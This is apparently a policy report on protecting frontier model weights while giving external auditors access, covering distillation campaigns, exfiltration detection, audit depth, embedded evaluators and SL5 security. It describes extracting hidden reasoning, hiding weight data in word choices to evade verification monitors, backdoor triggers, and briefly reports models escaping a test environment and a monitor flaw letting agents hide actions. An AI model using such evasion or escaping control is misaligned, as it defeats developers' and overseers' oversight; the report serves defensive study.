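A distilled model can become much better at the skills the distiller chose. But it learns little about subjects the distiller didn't ask about, and the answers don't reveal how the original developer trained its model. Safeguards may not carry over, because a distiller has no reason to collect refusals. A distilled model can therefore be more troubling to a government worried about weapons than its general ability would suggest.

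Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that distillation captures gains from reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model improves by having its attempts scored, and developers spend a growing share of their effort on it. Klein called the benefit to the copiers "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not measure it precisely.

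The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because a copier's model can then learn to imitate every step instead of only the result. Developers therefore often hide the full reasoning from customers, but evaluators commonly ask to see it, even at AL1, the shallowest of the three access levels described earlier.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

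| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match, so a limit on each account would barely have slowed them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with those of ordinary customers.

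Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic has a policy interest in these claims, since it supports American limits on chip sales to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits.

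OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a similar operation that began in early July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The operators got the reasoning out by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

The main evidence from outside the companies is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

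The advisory supports the claim that large campaigns took place, but it has weaknesses. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models or made a mistake. They may also have relied partly on what the American companies told them. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

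It is far less certain how much the Chinese models gained from the data than whether their makers collected it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, took hacking skills from American models to build GLM-5.3. A US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. If Anthropic is right, distillation helped give a dangerous ability to a model that anyone can download. The rating doesn't show how much of that ability came from Claude and how much from Zhipu's own work.

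### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Much of the work went into protecting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic sends the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier conversation in a way that led Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning.

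Anthropic's servers now check that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the servers reject the request or, if the customer prefers, continue without the reasoning. This check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on some earlier models. On several newer models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a distiller who is banned can't simply reuse the reasoning from a new account.

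Anthropic also uses an automated classifier to block extraction attempts. It wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

These figures come from Anthropic, which can measure only the distillation it detects. Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount. A cut of that size to the 16 million exchanges reported in February would leave 160,000, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware reports that some copiers avoid the defences by buying records of other people's conversations with the models. Those people used legitimate accounts, so their behaviour would not have looked suspicious.

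Developers could mistake evaluators for distillers. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts focused on a few skills, and many tests of a model's abilities fit that pattern. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a developer did this to an evaluator by mistake, her results would be wrong and she might never find out. Developers should exempt registered evaluators from altered answers and control their use through quotas and reviews instead.

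### What a small vetted group adds

Once a model is on sale, a few vetted outsiders add very little to the risk of distillation. An evaluator who sent 1,000 prompts a day for 20 business days would generate 20,000 exchanges, about 0.1% of the 16 million in the February report. A company that wanted to copy the model would find it easier to buy accounts from a reseller than to corrupt an evaluator, whose name and employer the developer knows.

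An unreleased model is different because those accounts don't exist yet. A distiller who reached it through an evaluator would get material that competitors could not buy. There is clearly demand for the newest model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Eight evaluators working at the rate above would together produce 160,000 exchanges, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Each exchange could also be more useful to a copier if it included the raw reasoning that customers never see. If the evaluators had a helpful-only model, the answers could include material the public version would refuse to give.

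How much a distiller gains from early access depends on whether and when the developer releases the model to the public. If the release comes a month later, the distiller has a month's lead over other copiers and has to spend part of it training. If the model is never released, the evaluators' transcripts may be the only outputs available to train on.

Most of this risk comes from an evaluator selling transcripts or a thief copying them from her employer's server. The developer can let evaluators read the model's reasoning on the developer's own machines and export only scores and selected extracts. It can also base each evaluator's quota on her test plan. Someone distilling the model usually wants a large and varied collection of transcripts, so a few thousand prompts on one subject are much less useful to him than unrestricted access.

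### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model's answers do not normally contain its weights, so an ordinary user cannot steal the weights through them. An attacker would first have to take control of the servers that produce the answers. The attacker could then replace the answers with pieces of the weights, which an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect. The time this would take depends on how much data the servers send out.

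For example, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, since 2^17 is roughly 131,000, so moving the whole file would take at least 470 billion tokens. One user who receives 100 tokens a second would need about 149 years to collect them. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second could send that many in about 5.4 days.

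A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to save space, with some loss of quality. Even then, 75 years is far too long for the theft to be worthwhile. A cap on how much one party receives protects the weights very well if the attacker has no other way to get them out. A cap on a whole public service protects them much less, because it has to be high enough to let every customer's answers through.

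In practice, an attacker could not use all 17 bits without turning the answers into gibberish, which customers would notice. The attacker would have to hide the data in normal text, for example by choosing between two almost equally likely words to signal a one or a zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to catch this. Models pick their words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If the developer reruns a prompt on a trusted server with the same seed, it should get almost exactly the same words. Too many differences suggest that someone has tampered with the original answer.

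The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and an attacker can hide stolen data among these differences. In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that their check would reduce what an attacker could take to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a service that sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. By then, the developer might have noticed the attacker or replaced the model with a better one.

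That figure makes the check look easier to use than it is. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried a simple version that raised an alarm at the first word it classed as dangerous. This version raised false alarms on nearly every harmless stream of answers and missed an attacker who did not know the seed. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. In the tests, it caught that attacker every time, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

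An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because he could tell exactly where a harmless difference was likely. On two of the four models, the method almost never detected him within 250 answers. But he leaked data very slowly on those two, hiding at most 0.046 bits in each token. The table applies the rates from the tests to the one-terabyte example.

| Tokens sent out per second | Bits hidden in each token | Time to move one terabyte |
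|---|---|---|
| 100 (one user) | 17, the theoretical maximum | 149 years |
| 5,000 (50 users) | 17 | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 (a public service) | 17 | 5.4 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18, the fastest attack without the seed | 1.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046, the fastest attack with the seed that mostly escaped detection | 5.5 years |

The attacker would probably be detected before those 5.5 years were up. A service of that size produces 250 answers in less than a second, so they would have to escape detection for far longer than the tests covered. However, all the models tested were much smaller than a frontier model, and Keri Warr, a researcher on both studies, works for Anthropic, so independent tests on larger models would be valuable.

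Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still carry small secrets. At the leak rates they failed to detect, 250 answers could hold a few hundred bytes, enough for several encryption keys. A key could be very valuable to a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

An unreleased model can have a much tighter cap than a public one because it has fewer users. Even if 50 evaluators each received 100 tokens a second around the clock, and an attacker used all of that output to smuggle out weights, extracting the terabyte would take about three years. A cap this tight is practical only if the developer serves the evaluators from separate machines. If the same machines also serve thousands of employees, or customers of other models, the cap has to allow for their traffic too. Evaluators who want to download raw activations would also need a looser cap, which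 is another reason to run their analysis where the weights are stored.

The developer also has to enforce the cap outside the servers that run the model, since an attacker who controls a server can switch off any limit set there. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind on the environments that hold its weights. It wants to make the limits low enough that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn where its data was going. Anthropic has not published the rates. Other leading developers may use similar limits, but none appears to have described them in as much detail.

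### What a stolen login opens

A thief with an evaluator's login usually gets unauthorised use and not the weights, as apparently happened with Mythos, because the account only lets him send prompts and read answers. Some other logins open much more:

| What the thief gets into | What he has at once | What he still needs to get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| An account for sending prompts | The model's answers | A way through the interface into the servers, and a way to get the file out |
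| An account for running analysis code on the model | Answers and approved results | A way past the isolation of the machine and the filter on its output |
| An engineer's login to internal systems | Documents, code and perhaps some protected machines | Permission to read the weights, often with a second person's approval, and a way past the egress limit |
| The systems of a partner that holds a copy | Possibly the weights themselves | Perhaps nothing more |

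Security specialists call moving from the first machine an attacker enters to the one he wants "lateral movement". A thief might start with an evaluator's login, find a flaw that lets him run his own program on the developer's servers, and then look for an account with permission to read the weights. If one thief in ten reached the weights, and one in ten of those got them out unnoticed, one stolen login in 100 would lead to a theft, which is the rate assumed in the earlier arithmetic about many parties.

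That rate may well be too low for a leading state, because the two steps are not independent. An agency skilled enough to reach the weights is probably also good at getting them out, while someone who bought a password from a criminal website is likely to fail at both. The developer can make theft less likely for every attacker by keeping the evaluators' service separate from its staff's systems, so that a login to one does not work on the other.

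A thief can also ask the model itself to attack the developer's machines, if his account lets the model write and run code on them. An unreleased model may be unusually good at this, and the evaluator's account may exist to test whether it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment with no thief directing them. A developer that gives evaluators a model that can run code should run the model's code on machines that have no connection to the ones holding the weights.

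## Whether remote access is enough for those who need it

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is a workable compromise only if outsiders can do their jobs remotely. For auditors, this depends mostly on whether the interface lets them examine a model's internals or only send prompts. Government agencies have a harder problem, because they may be unable to send their most important questions to a private company.

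### What prompts alone miss

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can find failures but can't rule out others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limit. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter.

Backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, can be hard to find by prompting alone. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^15 such sequences, so an auditor who sent a million prompts a day, each containing 1,000 new sequences, would need about 2,700 years to try them all.

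A tester with access to the model's internals can search for failures in a different way. She cannot change a word of text by a tiny amount, but activations are numbers, which she can change as slightly as she likes, and gradients show which small changes push the model towards the bad behaviour. If a modest push produces it, some prompt may well produce it too. Casper and colleagues call this a latent space attack, and they argue that a model that withstands one offers stronger reassurance than a model that has passed a list of prompts. The technique is still developing, and a hard enough push may cause behaviour that no real prompt would.

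Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model has but normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, so an auditor assessing how dangerous a theft would be should test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With prompts alone, she can collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to activations, the model's internal numbers, she can train a simple classifier to predict whether a user has identified as liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers.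 Success is weaker evidence that it is, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

Some problems are visible only in the developer's files. Casper and colleagues call access to data, code and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. They mention researchers who found child abuse material in widely used training datasets, a problem that a model's answers might never have revealed.

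*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also points out that such access shows how the system actually behaves and that deeper access brings more risk. It leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access may be enough for some questions. If the worry is that a model would help an amateur make a poison, asking a helpful-only version for instructions is about as direct a test as possible.

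The evidence for white-box audits also comes mainly from open models, and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which sells evaluations. But the argument about backdoors doesn't depend on who makes it. Prompting is a poor way to find something that a model, or whoever trained it, is hiding.

### What auditors say would be enough

Charnock and colleagues would vary the depth of access with the model. They think AL1, which allows prompting and provides basic information, may suit a minor update, while AL2 suits a large jump in ability and AL3 suits a step change or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They believe developers could offer AL2 now without significant security risk.

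They also describe ways that more of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. A developer worried about revealing its training methods could say less about them and give evaluators deeper access to the model instead. One that is short of time could provide log-probabilities, which give a precise answer from fewer samples. But even the complete training data and documentation may not help an evaluator find a backdoor if she can only send prompts.

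Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound verdict on one model can mislead people about the rest. One of their examples is a custom model whose weights the developer has moved to a customer's data centre. An auditor who tested only the flagship model might never hear of this copy, which could be the easiest one to steal. They propose four levels of assurance, with costs that they describe as very uncertain:

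| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Prompts to several versions, log-probability data and limited internal information | Intentional concealment, undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
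| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, inspection of the weights | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote all three papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker support than three independent endorsements.

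### Which tasks need a copy of the weights

Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing a model, from asking it standard questions to studying its internal mechanisms. An auditor could use all ten with what they call "de facto" white-box access, which allows running any process on the model but not copying its weights. Some audits don't involve using the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules, which they could do largely through documents and interviews.

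| Task | Access that would do | Does a copy have to leave the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous help | Prompts to a helpful-only version | No |
| Measuring an ability from fewer samples | Prompts and log-probabilities | No |
| Bringing out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | No |
| Searching for backdoors | Programs that use activations and gradients, run where the weights are | No |
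| Checking training data and company practice | Documents, data and interviews | No |
| Asking classified questions | A model on an approved network | Depends on who runs the machines |
| Continuing after the developer ends access | A copy held by the auditor or a neutral custodian | Yes |

Building an interface that allows all this safely is hard, and Casper and colleagues call it an open research problem. An auditor might reasonably ask to see the numbers entering and leaving one layer of the model. If the layer only multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, she sees x and y = Wx. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, she can solve for every weight from 10,000 independent pairs of x and y. The outputs she needs contain as many numbers as the table, so a tight limit on outgoing data would stop her from recovering much of the model. The developer should still be able to refuse such a request,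 and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling the resulting dispute.

Remote work on a model's internals is also slow when the auditor doesn't yet know what she is looking for. She may want to look at a result, change her program and try again fifty times in an afternoon, which is impractical if someone has to approve every output. Working at the developer's site would suit her better than holding a copy of the model.

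### When the developer controls the test

A developer that hosts the model can read auditors' questions, end their access or give them a different model from the one it uses. Auditors have a remedy for each of these, but some remedies weaken security.

Brundage and colleagues want tests to run in environments where the developer can't observe or influence them, so that it can't train its model to pass. OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using protected areas on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. This approach weakens security because the developer also can't read a thief's prompts unless both sides agree to open the sealed logs described earlier.

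A substituted model is easier to detect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record a statistical signature of the model they test and compare it with that of the product on sale. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to some harmless question 70% of the time and a modified version 60%. With 1,000 tries on each, the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can repeat the questions later from an ordinary account that the developer doesn't recognise.

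This adds almost nothing to the risk of theft. But a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as new standing instructions to the model. A match also doesn't rule out a stronger model that the developer never mentioned. To find one, auditors would need records of how the company uses its computing power, which would reveal much about its commercial plans.

The developer's power to end access is the hardest to limit. A contract could guarantee a minimum period of access and send disputes to an independent mediator. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. However, a developer must be able to shut off a stolen account at once. A sensible contract would let the developer suspend any login on suspicion of a breach, but require it to explain the suspension to the mediator and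 give the auditor a new login within a few days.

A copy held by a neutral custodian would protect the auditor more firmly, since the developer could not switch it off, but it would also mean defending a second set of servers. On the earlier made-up figures, that one copy would add about as much risk of weight theft as 100 remote evaluators. That is a lot of added risk when a good contract can mostly solve the same problem.

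### Testing on classified networks

Some government tests can't use an ordinary remote connection because the questions are secret. An agency testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon may have to compare the model's answers with classified facts, and even the choice of questions can reveal which facts matter. If the agency sent those questions to a commercial service, people without security clearances could read them on the service's machines or in its logs. Classified information may go only on systems the government has approved for it, so the model has to run on one of those.

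In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. According to the announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they build on older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had renegotiated. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

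Reports differ slightly on classified testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) said the models will undergo testing in classified environments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* said only that the agreements support such testing, which might mean it is an option rather than a firm plan.

It does not appear to be public whether any weights move to government machines under these agreements. Testing in a classified environment could mean that the developer hands over a copy. It could also mean that cleared staff of the developer or a cloud company run the model in an approved data centre, which the agency connects to over a classified network. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services for classified work, so they could probably keep their weights on machines they manage and give the agency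 remote access.

If an agency holds a copy of the weights, the developer loses control of that copy, as in any weight transfer. But an isolated network makes theft over the internet much harder, and a few agencies may protect the weights better than the developer does. Trusted hardware would help less than usual, because the server that releases the decryption key would also have to be on the isolated network, where the developer has little control over it.

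An agency can limit these risks by running only the secret part of its testing on the classified network. It can send questions about ordinary hacking or published biology through the same supervised interface that auditors use. If it still needs a classified copy of the model, it can then keep that copy for weeks instead of permanently.

### Bringing the evaluator to the model

In 2026 some auditors came to think that even good access to a finished model was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An outsider has to see the company at work to judge those procedures.

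On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this.

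In a small pilot from July 21 to August 11, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. An auditor sending prompts from outside would have had little chance of finding that flaw, because it was in OpenAI's internal system, not in the model's answers.

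Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
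| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff, and others on request |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work |

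The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic withholds information from the public because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

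OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and early versions of models.

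Having outside evaluators work inside the company removes several of the easiest ways to attack them. An evaluator there needs no remote login, and her transcripts never reach a small firm's server. But she becomes an insider, and she can remember what she saw and heard even if she isn't allowed to take devices home.

The added risk to the weights can be small. In the earlier example, 100 employees carried a 9.5% yearly chance of weight theft. Adding six evaluators, each as risky as one employee, would raise it to 10.1%. If each evaluator were ten times as risky as an employee, the total would be 14.8%. A developer can avoid most of this increase by letting evaluators examine documents, tools and training processes without permission to copy the weights.

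Training methods are much harder to protect from someone in the building. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it is willing to look for ways to share relevant details after internal approval. Anthropic also binds METR's team by agreement and keeps the team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Casper and colleagues reasonably counter that developers constantly recruit researchers from one another, so employees may carry more know-how to rivals than auditors do.

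Closing Slack to the assessors has a reasonable security motive, since the hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took technical details from it. Limiting the assessors to interviews with approved staff is harder to justify on security grounds. An approved engineer can reveal a training method as easily as anyone else, and the restriction may exclude the person who knows what went wrong. A developer could let assessors interview anyone in private but forbid questions about methods unrelated to safety. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, according to CNA.

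Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Deep access for a few days may therefore achieve less than narrower access for several months.

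A developer can end any of these arrangements. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence, because METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The right to publish gives evaluators some protection, since expelling them suddenly would embarrass the developer. Bank supervisors don't depend on this, because the law guarantees their access.

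### What the European code requires

The European Union has gone furthest in writing both access and security into its rules. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) applies only to the small number of providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

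According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates developers on safety, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must receive adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

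Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the code does not define exactly what access is adequate. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1, but accept that other readings are possible. Nothing on the access list requires a developer to give evaluators a copy of the weights.

The code also commits signatories to protecting their models from theft and unauthorised access. A company has to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, and keep the weights secure until it publishes or deletes them. Measures for unreleased models include encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of people who could obtain them, and hardening the interfaces that use them, for example by limiting the rate of output. A developer can meet these duties and still give evaluators access if they work through a hardened interface.

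The exception for companies that can't find evaluators could become a loophole. A developer might set security conditions that no small firm can meet and then report that it found no suitable evaluators. But it would have to persuade the EU's AI Office that its efforts were reasonable, which would be difficult if it had refused to lend evaluators a secure laptop or a room.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by demanding access to a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act says the Commission may request that access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A European regulator can therefore examine a model without obtaining its weights, and a developer that wants to sell in Europe can't simply cut off the regulator's access.

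## Whether state-level security shrinks the circle again

A regulator who examines a model through an API needs a connection to the machines that run it. SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, removes most such connections to stop a leading state that has made stealing the model a top priority. If developers adopt SL5 for their most capable models, evaluators may no longer be able to log in from their own offices. A government can also restrict access directly by telling a developer whom it may admit, as the US government did several times in 2026.

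### What SL5 demands

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan so far. It assumes an attacker equal to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack, a hundred times the budget of the standard state operation mentioned earlier.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force produced a draft of 43 controls in ten families in March 2026. The draft builds on a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards agency, and covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its participants include AI developers, data-centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The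 Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Under the draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines inside a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and no code runs there until staff have tested and signed it. The larger research network around the enclave may link several sites but has no internet connection. Every room with access to these systems is a "Red Zone", modeled on American intelligence facilities. It has shielding against leaked radio signals, no wireless devices and normally no windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors.

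The chips must hide their memory from the host computer, encrypt the data they send one another and resist tampering. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory. New chip features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants SL5 by 2029 has to press manufacturers for them now.

Everyone who works for the developer gets one of five sensitivity levels. People at the top level, who look after the weights, go through interviews and reference checks, rescreening every 13 months, and restrictions on the jobs they can take afterwards. Only they may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

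RAND's benchmark for SL5 adds armed guards and eight independent layers of defence, compared with two for SL3. Each of the eight should hold even if the other seven fail. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. One expert told RAND that even secret government networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year. It is therefore easier to predict what outsiders would lose without access than how much security a developer would gain.

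### Which requirements keep outsiders out

Only some of these requirements affect evaluators. Shielded walls and tamper-resistant chips make theft harder without limiting who can use the model, and a few other measures would make it safer to give evaluators access.

| Requirement | What it means for an outside evaluator |
|---|---|
| No connection to the internet | She can't log in from her own office |
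| Top-level vetting for unescorted entry | She needs that vetting or a constant escort |
| Only tested and signed code near the weights | She can study the model's internals, but slowly |
| Screening of all incoming data | Staff may hold back or read her test prompts |
| A cap on outgoing data | She can take away text and scores, but not large files of activations |
| Shielding, guards and tamper-resistant chips | Little or no effect |

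The ban on internet connections excludes the most people, because it ends the ordinary remote session described earlier. Remote inference could still continue between approved sites, since Thiergart and colleagues allow the research network to include distant offices connected through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. A government agency could build its own Red Zone and query a model in another city. A small evaluation firm could hardly afford its own Red Zone, so this would favour governments over independent auditors unless the developer or a public body paid for a shared site.

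The escort rule is less restrictive than it looks. If six evaluators worked in a Red Zone for 20 eight-hour days while two fully vetted employees watched them, the escorts would spend 320 hours in total. For a developer with 20 such employees, each working 160 hours a month, that is a tenth of their monthly hours. This is a substantial demand on their time, but a feasible one. The developer would also have to escort most of its own researchers, since even staff at the second-highest sensitivity level need an escort.

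The evaluators could instead apply for full vetting. The draft already assigns sensitivity levels to outside hardware developers, so including auditors would be a small step. However, anybody above the second level must accept limits on second jobs, which could be a problem for evaluators who work for several companies. Thiergart and colleagues also list the screening of non-US citizens as an unsolved problem. A British government tester with excellent vetting at home might still have no recognised way to get access.

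Screening incoming data could interfere with safety tests. Thiergart and colleagues classify jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, as malicious code, because a spy could use one to make a model act against its developer. Safety evaluators send jailbreaks as part of their work, so automated filters would flag many of their prompts. The developer's staff might then read those prompts before deciding whether to let them through, which would give the developer an early look at a test it should not see. It would be better to test a separate copy of the model that has no link to the systems the developer uses for research.

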